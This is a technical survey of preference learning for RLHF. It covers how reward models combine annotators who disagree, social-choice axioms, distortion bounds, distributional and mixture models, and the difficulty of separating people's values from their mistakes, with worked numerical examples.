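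Real decision times were much less useful. The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers, and the version that used decision times performed poorly. They suspect that the annotators' other tasks, such as rating categories and writing justifications, obscured the connection between decision time and strength of preference. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

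The best signal was how many of the four annotators agreed, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. This benchmark tests only whether a model puts the best answer first, so the gain shows that agreement helps a model learn rankings. It doesn't show that agreement measures strength of preference, because agreement is another measure of how often people choose an answer. Four people could all reject an answer with a typo and all reject one with a dangerous dose, but care more about the dose.

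## Fitting one model to people who disagree

When four annotators reject the same answer, only the strength of their objections is uncertain, but when they split two against two, a reward model with one score per answer also has to combine their conflicting preferences. Developers rarely choose a rule for this. They fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons at once, and the fitting procedure determines how the preferences are combined.

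Suppose 60% of people think answer A is better than answer B by 2 units of utility, and 40% think B is better by 6. If each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, people in the larger group pick A 88% of the time and people in the smaller group pick it 0.2% of the time. Over all comparisons,

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.53.$$

A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore scores A about 0.12 higher than B, but average utility favours B, because $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$.

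The 53% is a share of choices, but the average assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing in both groups. A gap of 6 could mean that people care a great deal or, as with the typo discussed earlier, only that they choose consistently. If 6 of the smaller group's units were worth only 2 of the larger group's, the average would favour A by 0.4, even though everyone's choices would stay the same.

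### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's answer but that the model does not receive. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any passing mistake. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most students a little time, but poorer students may lose the chance to afford college.

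They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

This is because, as mentioned earlier, the best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the scores can take any values.

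If people choose without error, each person adds to an option's Borda count only the share of other options they consider worse, however strongly they feel. Strength of preference has some effect when choices are noisy, but the effect soon levels off. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies utilities that are weighted sums of features. When the differences between answers are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's weights in which more decisive people count for less. The paper's formula implies that each person's influence approaches a fixed maximum as their preferences get stronger, much like a full vote. This is milder than the paper's own conclusion that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. In the 60/40 example, raising the smaller group's preference from 6 units to 600 would still leave A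 ahead, with 52.8% of choices.

No method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons, because different populations can produce the same data. If everybody preferred A by 0.12 units, people would also choose it 53% of the time, and the average would favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who choose without error. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that it also holds when each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. Even with two annotators, two options and unlimited data, the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large.

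Assumptions about how people disagree can avoid this problem. Aouad and colleagues assume that the disagreement is symmetric, so that for every person who values an answer more than average, another values it less by the same amount. Most people then prefer whichever answer in a pair has the higher average utility. Their "sign estimator" trains the reward model to agree with as many choices as possible, ignoring the margin. On simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%. But it would still favour A in the 60/40 example, where the disagreement is not symmetric.

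### Near-copies and the choice of comparisons

Borda counts depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A has the highest Borda count. If a developer then adds a near-copy of C, B overtakes A, because B beats C more often than A does.

| Answer | Average win rate among A, B and C | After adding a near-copy of C |
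|---|---|---|
| A | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| B | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| C | 17.5% | 28.3% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody's opinion has changed and a majority still prefers A to each of the other answers. The copy of C helps B because B beats C by a larger margin than A does, and that margin now counts twice. Language models often generate the answers that annotators compare, so near-copies are common.

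Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes any score. Regularised Bradley-Terry training fails this test. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset, and prove that this method passes. They tested both methods on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, and adding near-copies changed the scores from standard training much more than those from the weighted method.

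The repair requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two texts' numerical representations in a language model. It also assumes that each person values similar answers about equally. But "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly the same text, and a method that treated them as copies would ignore an important difference in dose.

Uneven sampling can also change the scores without any copies, as the earlier example of a cycle showed, and unlimited data would not remove this effect. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated the utilities of different groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and varied how often each answer option appeared in simulated comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136.

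They also argue that Borda counts promote mediocrity. In their example, one group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second group swaps the values for long and short, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, but the medium summary, with an average of 1, has the highest Borda count. Calling this mediocrity is a value judgment, though. The medium summary is the only one that every group values above 0, and some people would call it a fair compromise.

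### Which voting axioms the fit violates

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, tests voting rules against axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank answer A above answer B if everybody prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it.

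With unrestricted scores, Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everybody prefers to another has a higher Borda count. It fails majority consistency, as the near-copy of C showed. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss or nearly any other convex loss can violate both axioms.

Fitting one model to people who disagree can lose a preference they all share. Suppose there are two features, detail and clarity. Everyone gives clarity a weight of 1, but 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −2.

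| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A over B over C, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and C. Since A and B differ only in detail, this requires a weight of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on clarity, although everybody values clarity. A near-copy of C could lose a little detail and gain twice as much clarity. Everybody would prefer it to C, but the model would score it lower. Ge and colleagues start their proof from answers with these features and add near-copies.

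The restriction to fixed features matters because training a neural reward model usually adjusts the features as well as the weights its final layer uses to sum them. A large network may therefore come close to unrestricted scores. With fixed features, Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives priority to answers that win the most majority contests and respects every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than Bradley-Terry fitting but still violates them in some cases.

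Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing such basic tests, because developers usually collect one label per pair. Each recorded frequency is then 0 or 1, and Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how many others they beat. This is the Copeland rule, which puts an answer first if the majority prefers it to every alternative. When several annotators label the same pair, the researchers suggest keeping only the majority's choice, which would leave A on top in the near-copy example.

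This defence depends on having several labels per pair. With only one, the "majority" is a single person's choice, which is B 47% of the time in the 60/40 example. A reward model also generalises across similar pairs, so it may average many single labels back into frequencies and reproduce the Borda ranking. Majority labels prevent this, but they make a 53% preference look the same as a unanimous one. For weighted sums of fixed features, Ge and colleagues prove that any rule based only on majority results can reverse a unanimous preference.

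### How much average utility can be lost

Axioms show that a method can go wrong but not how much harm results. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm as distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 3 means people might get, on average, only a third of the utility they could have had.

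In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter $b$ sets how consistent people are, so that someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first with probability $\sigma(b)$. With unlimited data but only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

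when there are many possible answers. For large $b$, the results are:

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $b/2$, the best possible | About $b/2$, the best possible |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $b$ and $b^2/4$ | At least exponential in $b$, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |

At $b = 5$, people with the strongest possible preference choose the option they prefer 99.3% of the time, and the exact formula gives 2.53. Nash learning then guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility, while RLHF guarantees 16% if the policy is unconstrained.

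Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons can fail to reveal a small group's intense preferences. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With $b = 5$, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the data can't identify the answer the 20% prefer, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

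RLHF can do much worse because it compares answers indirectly. Suppose 97% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, and 3% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. When asked directly, people choose X over Y 71% of the time. But against Z, Y wins 3.6% of the time and X only 3.2%, because the 3% reliably choose Y. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X. If the starting model almost never produces Z and the policy has to stay close to that model, the policy must mostly produce X or Y. RLHF then favours Y, whose average utility is less than a sixth of X's. Nash learning avoids this by comparing the answers the policy could actually give.

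These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF's distortion is still exponential in the more natural arrangement where the comparison data come from the starting model itself. Setting the limits at 0 and 1 also builds in an assumption about how to compare people, because nobody's best answer can count for more than 1. Even with its guarantee, Nash learning can miss the best average, as it does in the 60/40 example by picking A.

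### What anonymous choices cannot show

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot show whether an even split comes from random answers, firmly opposed groups or people who would have declined to choose. A developer therefore can't tell from these data whether to collect more comparisons, personalise the answers or ask a follow-up question.

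Asking the same person twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement between people from a slight preference that everyone shares. In the 60/40 example, two randomly chosen people disagree 49.8% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 12.8% of the time. If everyone leaned slightly towards A, both figures would be 49.8%, so the gap between them measures lasting disagreement. Letting people abstain also identifies those who would rather not choose. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so annotators who remember their first answer would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

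Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal groups with different preferences, even if each person chooses only once. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider a population where half the people have the opposite utilities to the other half. Suppose half value long, medium and short summaries at 3, 0 and −3, and the rest value them at −3, 0 and 3. When people compare two summaries, each is chosen half the time, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. But when they choose among all three, the long and short summaries each get about 48% of the choices and the medium one gets 5%, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

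The paper relies on a theorem from econometrics, which shows that such choices determine the whole distribution of utilities if each utility is a weighted sum of known features. The features must vary enough, and people's types must be unrelated to the answers they see. Each person must also follow Luce's choice axiom, which would fail if some of the three answers were near-copies of each other.

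Knowing who made each choice helps more. With enough varied comparisons from one person, a developer can estimate that person's utilities, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Shirali and colleagues use as few as two answers known to come from the same person to estimate how much utilities vary between people and to correct DPO for part of the error this variation causes.

Shirali and colleagues also consider a dataset in which every type of user labels every pair. A developer can then recover average utility by training only on the pairs where all types agree. In the 60/40 example, one person from each group would agree about 12% of the time. When they agree, they choose B by about 55 to 1, because the person with the weaker preference is far more likely to choose against it. With more than three types, they prove that any loss of this kind that recovers the best policy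 has to discard every pair with disagreement, which wastes most of the data on the questions where people differ.

### Modelling the disagreement

Distributional preference learning replaces each answer's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, with

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right).$$

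Another version predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The spread represents hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data. The researchers use $r^2$ to measure the share of variation that the answers themselves explain.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the first version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model detected the conflict without information about which instructions each annotator had followed. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious versions rank answers by a score near the bottom of the predicted range instead of by the mean.

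| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule made the models safer but reduced helpfulness by about two points compared with the standard model. Predicting a distribution without that rule did not improve safety. The model that predicts a distribution treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can show that both are controversial but not that the people who like one dislike the other.

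Mixture models keep that connection by assigning people to types. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model. They use each annotator's choices to estimate how likely that person is to belong to each type, then retrain each copy with more weight on the annotators who probably belong to its type. Repeating these two steps gives one policy per type. A developer who needs a single policy looks for the one with the smallest worst-case regret across types, where a type's regret is how much worse off its members are than under the best policy for their type.

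They simulated annotators from opinion surveys in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 with this method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. In another test with one choice per person, two of the three simulated types had exactly opposite preferences. Choices among three options raised accuracy for those two types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. That is still far below the accuracy of about 76% that the researchers reached when they knew everyone's type. A distribution that unlimited data would reveal can therefore remain hard to learn in practice.

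Proportional methods give each group a share of the answers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want to stop a bare majority from deciding every answer, as it can under both RLHF and Nash learning. Full proportionality would mean picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer. Pairwise data don't contain enough information for this, because groups with different favourites can produce the same data. If half the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. The pairs also split evenly if half rank B over A over C and the other half the reverse, but then B is the favourite of half the people.

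Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of group sizes that fits the data and choose a policy that gives every group's favourite a minimum share. Their definition counts only first choices, so a compromise that everybody ranks second gets no share. Proportionality is also a poor goal for questions of fact, since a chatbot should not recommend a wrong dose to one user in ten even if 10% of annotators prefer it.

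Personal reward models avoid combining different people's preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes one model that infers a new person's utility function from a few of their comparisons. A simpler approach gives each annotator a single number for reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that this is restrictive because someone can be reliable on some prompts but not others. A single number also misrepresents principled disagreement, because a positive reliability can strengthen or weaken a shared preference but cannot reverse it. The 40% who prefer B would therefore look like bad annotators.

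Personalisation suits a choice such as the length of a summary, but it can't decide who should receive a kidney, because annotators cannot each have their own outcome. Personal models can still help there if a developer averages their scores and uses the result to relabel the data, as Shirali and colleagues suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a developer who knows who gave each label could also use ordinary RLHF to reach any weighted average of people's utilities, by changing how much each person's labels count on each question, though someone would have to choose the weights in that average.

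### What a minority is owed

Choosing among these methods means deciding what an outvoted group should get and whether people who care more should count for more. The table shows the result of each method in the 60/40 example, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The results for average utility, cautious scores and regret assume that the developer knows both groups' utilities and can compare them. The result for cautious scores also assumes that each group's utilities for A and B are equally far from zero, one above and one below.

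| Method | Answer given | Moral choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels or Nash learning | A | An outvoted group can get nothing, however much it cares |
| Average utility | B | A smaller group prevails if it cares enough |
| Cautious scores | B | People who strongly dislike an answer can block it |
| Smallest worst-case regret | A 25%, B 75% | A group's size doesn't matter, but its intensity does |
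| Proportional shares | A 60%, B 40% | Size determines a group's share, and intensity doesn't matter |
| Personal models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Nobody has to give way, if the answer affects only the user |

Counting how strongly people feel would help the students who need the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If 2% of annotators cannot bear any mention of vaccines, a cautious system that scores each answer at the 1st percentile of annotators' ratings would let them keep vaccines out of medical advice.

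Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility on technical grounds. A rule such as "maximise the lowest utility" can give different results when the arbitrary constant in each group's utilities changes, while a weighted average always gives the same ranking. Worst-case regret is also unaffected, because it measures each group against its own best policy. But weighted averages and worst-case regret still depend on the scale of each group's utilities, which requires a judgment about how to compare people. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

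A method's treatment of minorities also affects whether people answer honestly. If the developer averages stated utilities, people can gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Under a Borda count, they can gain influence by ranking a strong rival to their favourite lower than they really would. In the three-answer example, before the near-copy is added, A leads B by 67.5% to 65%. If a tenth of the population, all supporters of B who rank A second, claimed to prefer C to A, A's average would fall to 62.5% and B would win. Kim and colleagues require their method to limit such manipulation, so that no group smaller than the whole population can make the policy always give its favourite answer.

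## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

Annotators who answer honestly can still misjudge a risk, overlook an error or answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. The Bradley-Terry model treats whatever is consistent in people's choices as utility and whatever varies as noise, so it counts a consistent mistake as a value. Even a flexible model that represents both mistakes and values cannot separate them using choices alone, however many the developer collects.

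### Any behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which records what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

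Take a customer who always orders tea rather than coffee:

| What the customer values | How the customer decides |
|---|---|
| Tea | Always orders what they value most |
| Coffee | Always orders what they value least |
| Neither | Orders tea regardless |

All three accounts always predict the same orders, but an assistant that took coffee to be the customer's real preference would get every order wrong. Values are therefore not identifiable from behaviour, even with unlimited data.

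Preference models have the same ambiguity. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A may be better by 1 unit under the usual logistic link, or worse by 1 unit under a link that makes people less likely to choose an option the better it is. Kallus's method learns the link from data, and it rules out the second reading only by requiring the link to increase.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Starting from the simplest pair of values and planner that fits, a few more lines of code calculate the behaviour it produces, and a few more turn that behaviour into a new pair, in which the person values exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The new pair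 is therefore nearly as simple as the original. A pair can also be reversed with little extra code, by putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it would have to record, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is an argument rather than a proof, because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but only if they already knew the true pair.

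The researchers conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions whenever they judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree.

### What modest assumptions can settle

The mildest assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them. This rules out the explanation that a customer who always orders tea values coffee more, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that a person never makes mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. If every action counts as a success, the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. To call this a mistake, an observer has to assume something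 about what students want.

Tasks with known answers supply some of that information. A developer could plant factual errors in summaries, ask annotators to pick the more accurate of two, and measure how often extra length misleads them. The developer could then use this estimate to correct their other choices, if length misleads them in the same way there. But someone fooled by length in a news summary may have good reason to prefer a longer letter of condolence. For contested moral questions, the developer would have to settle the dispute before writing the answer key.

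Combining different kinds of feedback can also rule out some explanations, because an account of someone's values and mistakes that fits their choices may not fit what they say about those choices. But a remark such as "I chose that one by mistake" is also behaviour, and using it requires an assumption about when such remarks are accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

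A bias can even help a developer who understands it learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but an observer can learn from this choice only if they know about the optimism.

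### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn such biases. They simulated 12 people moving around grids towards squares with different rewards. Of the six who made no random errors, one planned perfectly, two discounted distant rewards in ways that made nearby ones tempting, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random errors.

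The researchers inferred each simulated person's rewards from their moves, then planned as well as possible for those inferred rewards. They measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. In one version, the network learned how people plan from tasks with known rewards. In another, it started as a near-perfect planner and then learned people's biases and rewards together.

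| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned from a near-perfect start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 96% | 48% | 72% |

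Learning did better on average than either fixed assumption, but mostly because it worked whether or not people made random errors. For the six simulated people without random errors, it did no better than assuming perfect planning. It helped most clearly with the two who made random errors and also discounted distant rewards. For them, learning from known rewards earned about 99% of the maximum, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed only random errors.

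Shah and colleagues concluded that using an imprecise neural planner reduces performance more than learning people's biases improves it, because the exact algorithm scored 98% for the perfect planner. Their full results support this only for people who don't make random errors, since the exact algorithm did badly with several of those who do.

Without the near-perfect start, the network was far worse at identifying what the behaviour was for, and recovered almost nothing of value. Yet it was better at predicting the perfect planner's moves on new grids, with 72% accuracy compared with 64% for the version that had the start. The experiment was a simplified simulation that assumed each person plans the same way on every grid, but it shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can arise in practice.

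### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Errors can also come from the developer's account of what annotators are judging. When people compare clips of a robot or a game, developers usually assume that they add up the reward collected in each clip, its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour, which they call regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. In a task without chance,

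$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $\sum_t r_t$ is the partial return. Both models use the logistic link, and differ only in the quantity that people compare.

Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
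| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −6 | −8 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose the clip of the robot approaching its goal 98% of the time.

A follow-up by Knox and others, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret and the developer assumes partial return. In this example, the learned reward would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A robot maximising this reward would still go straight to the goal. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, note that this kind of misreading preserves the best policy.

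But if all clips are equally long, a reward function with 1.5 added to every step fits the comparisons just as well. A step towards the goal then has a reward of 1.5 and a step away has a reward of −0.5, so the robot collects the most reward by going back and forth forever. Knox and colleagues found that this ambiguity severely hurt the partial-return model's performance in tasks that end when the robot reaches a goal, unless they added a correction.

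The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. People who judge outcomes without error prefer winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then lose on average. People who judge decisions prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the clip shows it losing, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

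Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes do not. The proof assumes that people follow the regret model, which requires them to recognise the best behaviour.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game in which every event had a price in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On new comparisons, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the option people chose was 54% under partial return, 57% under regret and 50% under guessing. Regret was the better model, but it still predicted individual choices poorly.

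With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did, but with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, because without them it did worse than random movement. The two models make the same predictions when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, so the choice between them matters mainly for systems that act over many steps.

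### What annotators expect the system to do next

The regret model assumes that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with whatever the annotator believes about the system's abilities. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives excellently, but worse if it sometimes swerves.

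An annotator with accurate values can give harmful feedback. Suppose a risky step leads to a point where the system can win 10 or lose 10, while a safe step earns 0. An annotator who expects the system to win will choose the risky step. If the trained system loses 60% of the time, that step is worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$ on average. A simulation of a similar problem tested four levels of random error in the system's movements. Annotators who assumed the correct level produced the best policy at three of the four.

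They also tested whether beliefs affect real choices. Three groups of 46 people (after exclusions) compared clips of a simulated car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and the third saw no video. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

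The videos changed participants' beliefs, judging by their written comments on the car's skills. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, which would change their choices in the same direction. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the change in choices came from beliefs and how much from values. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour during training.

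### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, comparing each guided group with people who received no such guidance.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
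|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording pushed answers towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Most groups were small, and the tests compared individual answers rather than people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

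People trained to calculate partial return gave answers that fit the partial-return model more closely than the untrained group's did, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse policies. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems.

They also suggest deliberately using several models. People who judge outcomes can tell a system that winning a lottery is better than losing, and people who judge decisions can tell it that buying a ticket is unwise. Both facts are useful if the developer knows which question each person was answering.

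Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their values without changing the values. They could study this in the game because they had assigned the values. When people answer from their own moral views, nobody has a known set of values to check the answers against, so the training is harder to justify.

Influencing how annotators answer is easiest to justify when it clarifies the question. If a doctor chooses the right treatment and the patient dies, people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and an instruction to judge the decision doesn't tell them what to value. Some influence is unavoidable, since any wording encourages some interpretation of the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers when they learned they were training a system, sometimes to teach it norms they didn't follow in their own judgments.

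Training annotators is much harder to defend when the model cannot represent what they think. Suppose a developer taught people to score kidney patients with a weighted sum. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would learn to count them, and someone who objects to ranking patients at all would learn to rank them. The model would fit their answers better because the training had removed the evidence against it. At a minimum, annotators should know how the developer will interpret their answers, and they should be able to decline to answer and to reject what the model infers about them. The interface in these studies included a "can't tell" button, but the researchers excluded those answers from the analysis.

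### How wrong a model can be

Since every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, it would help to know how much error reward learning can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this for systems that infer rewards from a person's behaviour rather than from comparisons. Let $f$ be the system's assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and $g$ the way they really do. The core of their definition is that $f$ tolerates $g$ up to an error $\epsilon$ if

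$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \leq \epsilon.$$

In other words, whenever a system that assumes $f$ infers $R_1$ from a person whose true reward function is $R_2$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ must be close. The main distance they use runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not, which cannot separate small errors from large ones.

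They derive exact conditions for tolerance and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. For example, suppose B is better than A by 0.05 units, but A always appears first and people have a slight habit of picking the first option, worth 0.1 units. People then choose A 51.2% of the time instead of 48.8%. A model that ignores the habit ranks the options in the wrong order, which is the maximum distance of 1, although behaviour changed by less than 3 percentage points. The error might be trivial if the options really are almost equally good, but it could be serious if a small gap hides an important difference, as with the hard-to-spot drug dose.

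Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied the same question in 2022, using the ordinary straight-line distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, as in the example, and large when they differ only in scale. Many of the 2022 results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit to the data has a single sharp peak, so a small change in behaviour moves the best-fitting rewards only a little. Where the fit is nearly flat, as it is for preferences close to certainty, the same change can move them a long way. Hong and colleagues left open whether real data usually meet the log-concavity condition.

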